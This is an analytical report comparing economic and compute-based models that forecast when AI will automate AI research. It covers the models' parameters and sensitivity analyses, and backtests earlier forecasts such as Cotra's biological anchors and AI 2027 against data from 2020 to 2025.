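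A correction in January 2026 made the model's dates slightly later and its takeoff a little slower. The next month, Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which reduces the model's 33 parameters to eight. It leaves out research taste and treats all research tasks as one kind of work. In the notation used here, with f for the share of tasks that AI can do,

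dA/dt = [L / (1−f)]^a · C^z · A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (M / (C · A))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and a and z are the exponents for labor and compute. M is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly AI's share of the tasks rises. People work only on the tasks AI can't do. If AI does 90 percent of all tasks, ten times as many people are available for each remaining task. Kwa assumes AI always finishes its tasks first, so the overall pace depends on how quickly people finish theirs.

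The main assumptions are:

- Software improves fivefold a year in January 2026.
- AI can already do 25 to 50 percent of research tasks, which makes labor 1.33 to 2 times as productive.
- The exponents a and z add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labor accounts for 12 to 35 percent of the total.
- β is between 0.3 and 1.
- Raising f from 50 to 73 percent takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.
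- Staff doubles every year and compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly.

Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and calls its parameter values "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around. At the midpoints, a is 0.21, z is 0.69 and β is 0.65, so the returns to all inputs together are 0.90/0.65, or 1.38, but the returns to labor alone are only 0.33. With these exponents, going from no automation to 99 percent automation multiplies the labor available for each remaining task by 100 but raises research effort only 2.6-fold.

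The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in late 2032. By 2035, most simulations show 300 to 3,000 times today's research output and software that is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Much of this increase comes from buying more compute. At the midpoint parameter values, growth in staff and compute would sustain software progress of about 3.4-fold a year in balanced growth, not the starting rate of fivefold, which shows that nobody fitted the parameters to history together. Software does grow more slowly than exponentially in METR's simulations.

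### Linking software to hardware and the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector can help research in the others, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues later used the same approach in their models.

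A simplified example shows how a second sector can change the outcome. Suppose the supply of AI labor is proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency, and research tasks combine with an elasticity of one. Let f_S and f_H be the automated shares of software and hardware research, with r_S and r_H as the returns. With spending held fixed, growth accelerates if

f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H > 1

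If r_S is 0.8, fully automated software research can't sustain an acceleration by itself. But with Davidson's earlier hardware estimate of r_H = 5.2, automating 5 percent of hardware research adds 0.26, bringing the total to 1.06. The hardware term does take longer to have an effect.

In the main simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI progress but assumed the automation shares, so the result isn't a forecast of when an explosion would begin. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

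Epoch AI deliberately left part of this economic loop out of *GATE*. In the model, a richer economy invests more in AI, but AI doesn't speed up research on the rest of the economy's technology. If it did, growth would go to infinity for many parameter values, and the planner's calculation would no longer work. Epoch AI acknowledges that the omission could make its estimates of AI's economic effects too conservative.

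### The models in one notation

The table converts each model's values to r and σ. Where a paper reports ρ, the conversion is σ = 1/(1−ρ). The METR returns use the midpoints of METR's ranges.

| | Davidson (2023) | *GATE* | AI Futures | METR | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.25 for software, 5.2 for hardware | Software: 1.25 on labor, 0.44 on spending | 0.79 in the median case, from research taste alone | 1.38 on labor and compute, 0.33 on labor alone | No single value; explosive if all loops together outweigh diminishing returns |
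| Substitution (σ) | Constant within each of three production functions | 0.61 between tasks in the economy | 0.33 between coding tasks, 0.87 between labor and compute | 0 between tasks, 1 between labor and compute | Allows for bottlenecks |
| Automation schedule | 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks over 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute | 10% to 100% of all tasks over 5.9 orders | S-curve that reaches full automation of coding, then research taste | S-curve from 25–50% of AI research in January 2026, never reaching 100% | All software research and 5% elsewhere |
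| Data window | 2006–2022 for hardware returns | Earlier studies; simulation starts in 2025 | Time horizons up to late 2025 | Starting values for January 2026 | Recent trends in AI progress |
| Set from data | Hardware returns | Current growth rates, compute's share of output, returns from earlier studies | Trend in time horizons, rate of progress through the human range | No statistical fit | Trends in AI progress |
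| Set by judgment | Halved software returns, size of the gap | Target for full automation, software cap | Time horizon needed to automate coding, many others | All ranges | Automation shares |
| Headline output | About 3 years from 20% to 100%; full automation in 2040 | Full automation in 2034 | All coding automated in 2029 or late 2030, depending on the author | 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 | Infinite growth within 6 years |

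A higher r in the top row doesn't mean a more explosive model. Davidson's model and *GATE* both have an r of 1.25, but only Davidson's has AI doing research. METR's model has a higher r, 1.38, but its returns to labor are too low for automation to sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of compute.

### Different speeds and starting dates

The age of the data accounts for much of the gap between the oldest forecast and the newer ones. Davidson's model gave 2040 partly because he expected compute and algorithms to improve more slowly than they have. With newer data on both, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures. That is about as early as the AI Futures forecast, even though Davidson's model still takes its target from the human brain.

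Modelers also disagree about how fast software is improving now. *GATE* starts with a doubling every year and cites studies of image recognition and text prediction. METR starts with a fivefold improvement every year, close to the sixfold estimate that Ho, Denain and colleagues derived from benchmarks.

Even authors who extrapolate the same measure can get different dates. If Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures authors, replaces his steepening time-horizon curve with a plain exponential and changes nothing else, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrives in 2030. He suspects the recent acceleration came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which can't continue at the same pace once it takes up most of the training compute.

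Starting shares of automation are hard to compare because they refer to different work. Epoch AI's 10 percent comes partly from compute's share of world output and partly from a study of how automation changed work between 1987 and 2017. METR's 25 to 50 percent covers AI research in early 2026, where coding agents are already common, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure.

Converting the schedules to the same interval makes them easier to compare. Going from 20 percent automation to full automation takes 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute in Davidson's model and 5.3 in *GATE*. In METR's model, going from 20 to 99 percent takes 7.4 at the midpoint, with a range from 3.9 to 10.9. METR's date is therefore earlier because its model starts farther along and grows faster, not because the path is shorter.

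### What counts as research input

AI Futures gives an unusually direct measure of the effect of adding compute as an input, because its earlier model, behind *AI 2027*, counted only labor. Co-author Eli Lifland compared the two models using his median parameters. The newer model put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, about five years later, in December 2031 instead of January 2027. Including experimental compute accounted for about one year of that delay.

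Slower projected growth in compute and staff added another year, as did changes to other parameters. The remaining two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model implicitly set β to zero, so doubling research speed would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software. It also overestimated how much partly capable AI would help, in part because of a programming error.

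Kwa and Lifland disagree about how easily labor and compute replace each other. Lifland rejected an elasticity of substitution of exactly one because infinite compute would then produce infinite progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa replied that infinite compute might well speed up progress a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He added that the choice of elasticity hardly matters, because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the years he models.

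With equal weights, a tenfold increase in compute raises research effort 3.2-fold at σ = 1 and 2.9-fold at the AI Futures value of 0.87. A hundredfold increase raises it 10-fold at σ = 1 and 6.8-fold at 0.87. Kwa is right about the lower end of his range, but at the upper end the increase is about a third smaller at 0.87 than at 1.

The disagreement about substitution between tasks looks much bigger, but it matters less the more weight a model gives compute. If AI does 99 percent of tasks and AI labor is plentiful, human researchers get as much done as 100 times their number would when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0. At the AI Futures value for coding, 0.33, they get as much done as 1,000 times their number. In METR's equation, research effort rises only with the 0.21 power of labor, so these gains shrink to 2.6-fold and 4.3-fold.

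### When authors overrule the model

Forecasts that readers attribute to a model sometimes include the authors' adjustments. With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model puts the Automated Coder in late 2030, but his overall forecast is mid-2032. He added about a year and a half because the model probably contains errors he doesn't know about, and because training data might become scarce. He also moved the date by which he is 90 percent confident the Automated Coder will exist from 2062 to 2085.

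With Kokotajlo's parameters the model gives 2029, and his overall forecast is 2030. He intuitively favored a date earlier than his overall forecast, but he mostly deferred to the model. The two co-authors' parameters give results about a year apart in the same equations, and their overall forecasts differ by more than two years.

Lifland adjusts his takeoff forecast in the other direction. His simulations give a 43 percent chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, which he raises to 60 percent. He raises the chance of getting there in under one year from 26 to 30 percent. The model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and it doesn't allow for laboratories switching to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo makes similar adjustments and trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates. For takeoff, he thinks the choice of model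 currently matters more than evidence about parameter values.

These adjustments are reasonable, but they make it harder to tell what the calibration contributed. Lifland's overall date is close to METR's median for a different milestone, although his model's output is about two years earlier than METR's. Readers can compare models more fairly using the output before adjustment, and take the adjusted figure as the authors' best forecast.

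### Bringing METR and GATE together

METR's model is simple enough to test one change at a time. With every parameter at the midpoint of its range, a year-by-year calculation reaches 99 percent automation in late 2032, the same as the published median. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption to its value in *GATE*, which puts full automation in 2034.

| Change to METR's model | Date of 99 percent automation |
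|---|---|
| None | Late 2032 |
| Tasks substitute more easily (σ = 0.61 instead of 0) | Late 2031 |
| Lower returns (r = 1.25 instead of 1.38, by raising β) | First half of 2033 |
| Slower software progress at the start (twofold a year instead of fivefold) | Late 2033 |
| Less automation at the start (10 percent instead of 37.5) | 2036 |

Changing the initial rate of software progress brings the two dates closest. Cutting it from fivefold to twofold delays METR's result by only about a year, because slow early progress leaves more of the easy improvements for later. By 2032, software is improving at almost the same rate in both runs. Starting with less automation has a larger effect and overshoots the target date, but the 10 percent starting figure is for the whole economy and is probably too low for AI research.

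Even when their dates match, the models still differ in how much progress comes from software and how much from chips. In the METR run with slower initial progress, software has improved about 4,000-fold by late 2033. At that level, the software cap in *GATE* would already have slowed software progress to about a tenth of its normal rate, so chips would have to provide nearly all of the remaining growth.

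## Finding which parameters drive the result

Modelers use sensitivity analysis to learn which inputs a forecast depends on and where better data would help most. In the comparison with *GATE*, the starting share of automation changed METR's date more than the starting rate of software progress did. Which inputs matter most can depend on the procedure and the range the modeler assumes for each input.

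### Changing one input at a time

The simplest procedure varies one input across its range, holds the others at their best estimates, and records how the result changes. It is common, but in a nonlinear model the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, which this procedure keeps fixed. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review of sensitivity analysis across many fields, covers 18 papers in economics and finance. Sixteen of them used nonlinear models, yet eight of the 18 varied one input at a time and five varied all inputs together.

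For example, suppose AI's time horizon must double 15 more times before AI can automate all coding. The table shows how long those doublings take.

| First doubling takes | Each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last | All doublings take equally long |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 months | 60 months |
| 7 months | 56 months | 105 months |

From a baseline of 32 months, a slower first doubling adds 24 months and a plain exponential adds 28. Making both changes together adds 73 months, which is more than the 52 an analyst would expect from testing each input separately.

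Both inputs strongly affect the date in the AI Futures Model, as does the time horizon required for full automation of coding. According to Kwa's note for METR, changing the curvature of the trend alone can move that date from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. In users' tests, switching to a plain exponential delayed the date by five to about ten years. Kwa doesn't think a forecast should depend so heavily on curvature, because time horizons are too poorly defined to determine it precisely. He expects direct measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers to give much tighter estimates.

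For his own model, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time and drew the others at random from their ranges. Two parameters delayed 99 percent automation the most: the idea-difficulty exponent β and how much more effective compute further automation requires. Neither has an enormous effect by itself. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date is still 2034. The date reaches 2036 only if going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes more than 37 times as much effective compute. A date after 2036 would require high values of both.

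The weight on labor relative to compute has a modest effect on Kwa's date for automation. Automation multiplies labor and chip purchases multiply compute, so research effort rises quickly whichever has more weight. If compute were fixed, the weight on labor would matter a great deal, because METR's returns to labor alone are far below one. A parameter can therefore have little effect on the date of automation and still determine whether software progress can sustain itself afterward.

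### Drawing every input at once

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every input from its assumed range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. It includes combinations of inputs that changing one at a time would miss. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from Davidson's 2023 model, uses ranges that reflect his own beliefs. The median date for full automation is 2043, three years later than with his best-guess settings. Full automation comes before 2030 in a tenth of the runs and after 2070 in a fifth.

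Going from 20 to 100 percent automation takes 2.9 years in the median draw, but less than 0.8 years in a tenth of draws and more than 12.5 in another tenth. This spread could come from one badly measured input or from a dozen moderately uncertain ones, and the figures don't show which. Epoch AI also ran the simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the compute that full automation requires, which tests the effect of one assumption but doesn't rank the inputs.

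### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', do rank them. They measure how much of the variance in a model's result would disappear, on average, if somebody learned the true value of one input. For an outcome Y and an input x, the index is

S = 1 − E(Var[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

Var(Y) is the variance across all draws, and E(Var[Y | x]) is the average variance that remains once x is known. S ranges from 0, when knowing x doesn't reduce the variance on average, to 1, when x completely determines the outcome.

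Tadepalli applied this to his simulation of a software intelligence explosion. The outcome is 1 if a draw has both efficiency returns and capability returns above one, and 0 otherwise. If a share p of draws meets both conditions, the variance of the outcome is p · (1−p). The variance is zero when every draw has the same outcome and largest, at 0.25, when the draws split evenly.

| Input | Share of variance |
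|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 0.45 |
| Growth of research effort | 0.11 |
| Spread of task lengths (k) | 0.02 |
| Substitution between research tasks (σ) | 0.02 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Growth of time horizons | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency progress, jointly | 0.24 |

Because 49 percent of draws end in an explosion, the variance of the outcome is 0.25. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would cut it to about 0.14 on average. That is still a lot of uncertainty, the same as for an event with a 16 percent chance of happening.

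The indices for the other five inputs add up to 0.16, but learning all five together would remove 0.24 of the variance. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) explains that the index for a group also includes interactions among its members, which account for the extra 0.08. The index for efficiency progress (0.45) and the index for the group (0.24) add up to 0.69. The remaining 0.31 comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other five inputs.

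These interactions arise because both conditions must hold. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none ends in an explosion, so learning the other inputs would not change the prediction. Among the fastest fifth, 85 percent end in an explosion, and the other inputs determine which ones.

An input's total index is its own effect plus its interactions with other inputs. For efficiency progress, it is 0.45 + 0.31, or 0.76. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) treats an input as having no influence only if its total index is close to zero. Tadepalli's indices for single inputs leave out interactions, so a value of 0.02 doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant.

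### Why substitution looks unimportant

The elasticity σ has an index of only 0.02, even though takeoff modelers argue about substitution more than almost anything else. In Tadepalli's model, σ affects only the capability condition. Raising it across his range, from 0 to 0.83, multiplies the capability returns almost sixfold. But with the other inputs at their central values, these returns are already 1.35 at σ = 0, so the condition holds across the whole range. The capability condition alone prevents an explosion in only 7 percent of draws.

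This σ describes substitution between research tasks. Because the model has no experimental compute, the breakdown doesn't show how easily labor can replace experiments, which could decide the outcome. If experiments need as much compute as before, and compute and labor are complements, Whitfill and Wu's condition implies that no explosion occurs for any positive β.

If an analyst gives that possibility even odds, independently of the other inputs, and otherwise keeps Tadepalli's simulation, the share of draws that end in an explosion falls from 49 to about 25 percent. The question about experiments then has an index of 0.32, and the index for efficiency progress falls to 0.15. The question about experiments would be the most important uncertainty, but the original breakdown could not rank it because the model left it out.

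### When the assumed range decides the ranking

Efficiency progress and the growth of research effort affect the efficiency returns equally strongly, since the returns are one divided by the other. A ten percent error in either changes the returns by about ten percent. Efficiency progress ranks much higher mainly because Tadepalli gave it a wider range. Its highest value is almost five times its lowest, compared with only 1.8 times for the growth of research effort.

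The table shows how much r varies across five possible growth rates of software and three of research effort, all taken from published estimates or calculated from them.

| Software growth per year | Research effort grows 0.88 | Research effort grows 1.15 | Research effort grows 1.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
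| 1.84 | 2.09 | 1.60 | 1.24 |

Suppose one analyst considers software growth rates of 0.92, 0.99 and 1.10 equally likely, and does the same for the three research effort growth rates. Then r is above 1 in three of the nine combinations, or 33 percent, and only when research effort grows at 0.88. The growth of research effort has an index of 1 because knowing it determines whether r is above 1, while the growth of software has an index of 0 because knowing it leaves the probability at 33 percent.

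Another analyst uses the full interval for text prediction and considers 0.59, 0.99 and 1.84 equally likely. The middle value is the same, but r now exceeds one in four of nine combinations, or 44 percent, which makes the variance 4/9 · 5/9 = 0.247. If software grows at 0.59 or 1.84, the outcome is certain. If it grows at 0.99, one combination in three is above one, which leaves a variance of 0.222. The average remaining variance is a third of that, or 0.074, so software growth has an index of

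1 − 0.074 / 0.247 = 0.70

The index for research effort drops to 0.10, and interactions account for the other 0.20. An analyst would recommend collecting better data on research inputs if using the narrow range, but measuring software progress if using the wide one.

*Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions also changed the order of the indices. A related paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018), suggests giving each input a wide distribution centered near its best estimate, then checking how the indices change when the distributions do.

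Tadepalli's ranking of efficiency progress would probably not change under such a check. He set the width of its distribution by averaging the widths of four estimates. Three have published intervals, and for the scale-independent estimate, which has none, he used the width for text prediction. The average ignores the disagreement among the central values, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. If each draw instead came from one of the four estimates, with his weights and the same four widths, the share of explosions would stay near 49 percent by an approximate calculation, and the index for efficiency progress would rise from 0.45 to a little over 0.5.

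### Inputs that move together

The indices add up to one in this way only if the inputs are independent. Tadepalli draws his independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated data sources. But efficiency progress and software's share of time-horizon growth are related, because the share depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved faster than he assumes, both inputs would probably be higher, and more draws would meet both conditions.

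Correlation between the two conditions can't change his main result much if each condition is met as often as before. Since 56 percent of draws meet the efficiency condition and 85 percent meet the capability condition, between 41 and 56 percent must meet both, whatever the correlation.

Laboratories that expand faster should also improve their software faster, so the growth rates of research effort and software efficiency may be positively correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms would narrow the 95 percent interval for efficiency returns from 0.45–2.52 to roughly 0.54–2.1. If the rates are correlated, independent draws exaggerate the extremes because they too often pair rapid software progress with slow growth in research.

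METR's model also draws its main assumptions independently, and some combinations conflict with what Kwa believes about the past. Suppose AI could do half of research tasks in January 2026 and automation is as slow as his range allows. If effective compute grew 13-fold during 2025, as his growth rates imply, AI could have done 35 percent of research tasks in January 2025, but Kwa describes automation before 2025 as minimal. A share of 25 percent in January 2026, with the fastest automation in his range, gives 6 percent for January 2025, which fits his description much better. High starting shares should therefore be paired with fast automation, and drawing the two independently gives too much weight to high starting shares with slow automation.

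### From shares of draws to probabilities

The share of draws that produce an outcome is a probability only if the input ranges and the correlations between inputs reflect what somebody believes. By Tadepalli's own account, his 49 percent does not meet this condition. *Monte Carlo analysis* labels its figure of 74 percent the "Probability of slow takeoff". That label is easier to defend because the ranges reflect Davidson's beliefs, but it still depends on his equations being right and on his having accounted for any correlations.

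Forethought's roughly 60 percent chance of acceleration also depends on a range set by judgment, a factor of three above and below the median r. A factor of two would give 63 percent and a factor of ten would give 54 percent. As the range widens, the figure approaches 50 percent, so a result near 50 percent can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that the modeler knows very little.

Simulations also don't account for mistakes in the model itself. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland recalls that the forecast behind *AI 2027* put the arrival of a superhuman coder at December 2028. His own median was 2030, to allow for unknown problems, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. One of those problems was a programming error, which varying the input values would not have revealed.

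## Testing the models against 2020 to 2025

Comparing an old forecast with later events can sometimes reveal mistakes that simulations can't, because every run shares them. Three forecasts are old enough to test this way: Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report of 2020, Davidson's takeoff model of 2023 and the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025.

### Conditions for a fair test

A backtest compares a model's output with data its author didn't have. The parameters therefore have to stay as they were at publication, but AI forecasters often revise theirs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed to fully automate coding from three years to one. These changes probably improved the forecast, but a backtest of the original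 model still has to use the old values.

A model should be tested only on data from after its publication, since one fitted to the chips of 2022 will describe 2021 well. It should also be compared with a trend line drawn on the same day. If the trend line predicts just as accurately, the model's extra equations have not improved the forecast. Trend lines can also fail. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd projected AI capabilities at the end of 2026 assuming a "continuation of trend". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that this projection was too slow. Superforecasters and AI researchers had also expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much.

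There are records of spending, training compute and hardware prices, so analysts can test forecasts of them fairly well. Algorithmic progress is harder to test because the estimates vary so much. The feedback from AI to research is barely testable, since AI did little research before 2025. Software that improves threefold a year without AI help improves 243-fold in five years. If AI help had made that progress 5 percent faster throughout, the improvement would have been 320-fold. That difference would be hard to detect, because the confidence interval for progress in text prediction, 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, compounds to between 19-fold and 9,900-fold over the same period.

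### Cotra's 2020 report

Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much effective compute it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimated when developers would have that much. The requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements, using a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast hardware would get cheaper. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her large error was on algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year, when the measured figure is 200 percent, or a threefold improvement each year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates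 of 2025* gives the same threefold rate for the yearly fall in development costs.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. She lowered this rate because she reasoned that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that nobody has built, and that such an AI might need progress on several separate problems. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment halved a rate that was already only half of what Epoch AI later reported. Using the study's rate unadjusted would have been more accurate, though still far off. According to Astral Codex Ten, the study's rate was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings.

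According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Training compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate they had expected for compute and algorithms combined. Over five years, the expected rate compounds to a 600-fold increase and the actual rate to 140,000-fold. If Cotra's 3.6-fold total included 1.3-fold yearly growth from algorithmic progress, she must have expected training compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year. Starting from the roughly 10^23 operations used for GPT-3, the largest training run would then have reached 1.6 × 10^25 operations by 2025. At the measured rate, it would have reached 6 × 10^25. Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

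The measured rates are also uncertain. Other Epoch AI estimates of growth in training compute are four- to fivefold a year. The threefold figure for algorithms is close to the estimate from 231 language models, some from well before 2020, so it partly reflects progress made before Cotra published.

She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* thinks she shouldn't have published an estimate with so many caveats. But others were able to find the error because she published the estimate with its components.

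A better treatment of uncertainty might have exposed it earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, now of Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values instead of distributions for algorithmic efficiency and for the halving time of compute prices. Her forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster.

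Cotra's structural assumption that better algorithms act as a multiplier on compute has done better than her numbers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected some new paradigm to make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds no such break by early 2026, although time horizons began to grow faster around 2024. Cotra's forecast of 2050 can't be graded yet. Critics call it too late because current forecasts are earlier, but those forecasts could also be wrong.

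### Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson estimated hardware returns from chips released up to 2022, and his model measures algorithmic progress relative to 2022. Data from 2020 to 2022 therefore already informed its calibration, so only 2023 to 2025 can test it. That period is short and began just as investment surged.

With the original settings, the share of world output spent on chips grows 19 percent a year, the share of chips used for AI training grows 55 percent, and world output grows 3 percent. Together, these make spending on training grow 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold in Epoch AI's data. Hardware improves slowly in these settings, while Epoch AI measured improvement of at least 35 percent a year. Research inputs for software grow 18 percent a year, which at an r of 1.25 gives software progress of 1.18^1.25, or 1.23-fold a year. Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.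 This is lower than Astral Codex Ten's figure of 3.6-fold and makes Davidson's error larger than Cotra's.

The predicted share of tasks automated is much harder to check. Davidson estimated that full automation would take 10^36 operations, 20 percent automation 10^32, and 1 percent 10^30. The best systems of late 2024 had an effective compute of roughly 10^27, so by his estimates they should have been able to automate almost nothing. Crox guesses that they could have automated between 1 and 10 percent of AI research tasks, with a central guess of 2.5 percent. If so, Davidson overestimated the compute required by almost four orders of magnitude. But no one has measured this share, and it covers only AI research, which is easier to automate than the whole economy.

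Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model predicts full automation around 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. That date also depends on a guess about how much compute automation requires. Updating the growth rates alone moves full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and lowering the compute requirement alone moves it to 2032. Making both changes gives late 2028 in Crox's central scenario, and about 2030 when averaged with his more and less aggressive scenarios. The measured growth rates explain roughly half of the change, and the rest comes from the guess about compute, which has not been backtested.

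### AI 2027 after nine months

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027, with a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence in the last year. In February 2026 they compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives each quantity a pace, where 1 means that progress was on schedule and 0.5 means that it was half as fast as predicted.

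The overall pace was about 65 percent, calculated by averaging within categories first. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent, but seven of them concern compute, which the authors consider less informative than direct measures of capability.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, they predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. Forecasters in an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes, also overestimated progress, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year when the result was 81. Compute grew mostly on schedule, except that the authors think no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Most of their qualitative predictions held up, including that coding agents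 would be useful but unreliable. They had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was closer to 0 to 2 months.

The prediction most relevant to feedback was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, and it received a grade of only 17 percent. AI Futures Project explains that the authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 because a METR trial published after the scenario found that programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Their estimate for late 2025 was then about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of them says the low grade mostly reflects this change in the level of uplift, not slower growth. The grade therefore shows that their starting estimate was too high, but it is little evidence of how fast uplift grew during the year.

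The 65 percent pace is also limited evidence about how fast takeoff itself would go. In April 2025, the scenario's takeoff was due to start in 21 months and end in 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors get mid-2028 to mid-2030. These calculations lengthen takeoff because benchmarks, valuations and uplift lagged in 2025, when people still did most of the research. The 2025 data don't show that research by AI would be slower by the same proportion.

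In a later note, the authors explain that the scenario used their single most likely year, 2027, and that their medians were somewhat later. Real progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario and still match their median forecasts.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives growth as a factor per year. Cotra's figure for training compute is the one implied by her total.

| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
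|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | Too low by a factor of 2.3 |
| Cotra (2020) | Training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | Too low by a factor of 1.3 |
| Cotra (2020) | Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | Too low by a factor of 3.0 |
| Davidson (2023) | Spending on training | 1.9 | 2.6 | Too low by a factor of 1.4 |
| Davidson (2023) | Algorithmic progress | 1.23 | 3.0 | Too low by a factor of 2.4 |
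| Davidson (2023) | Effective compute | 2.5 | 10.7 | Too low by a factor of 4.3 |
| Davidson (2023) | Tasks automatable in late 2024 | Under 1% | 1–10% of AI research (a guess) | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | 10% too low |
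| *AI 2027* (2025) | Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months too early |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Time horizon at 80 percent success, corrected curve | Pace of 1 | 1.04 | Slightly too slow |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Time horizon at 80 percent success, curve as first published | Pace of 1 | 0.66 | Too fast |

The last two rows use the same measurements. The original graph contained an error, and the corrected version shows a typical run of the model in which AI reaches superhuman coding in March 2027. A strict test of what was originally published would use 0.66. The figure of 1.04, from the corrected graph, is a better test of the underlying model, but that curve was calculated after the error was found.

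### A right date from wrong inputs

A forecast of when AI reaches some level depends on a distance and a speed. With constant growth, the number of years is

log(required effective compute / current effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11.7 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. A forecaster who assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year and a distance of 6.5 orders of magnitude would also get 11.7 years, so the date would be right even though both inputs were badly wrong. After five years, effective compute would have grown by 5.1 orders of magnitude instead of the 2.8 the forecaster expected, so testing the inputs would reveal the error long before testing the date could.

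Cotra was less lucky, because her errors were mostly in the same direction. Some did cancel within her estimate of the distance, where she averaged very high and very low biological comparisons. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the most plausible comparison, a human brain planning over hours or days, would hardly have changed the result.

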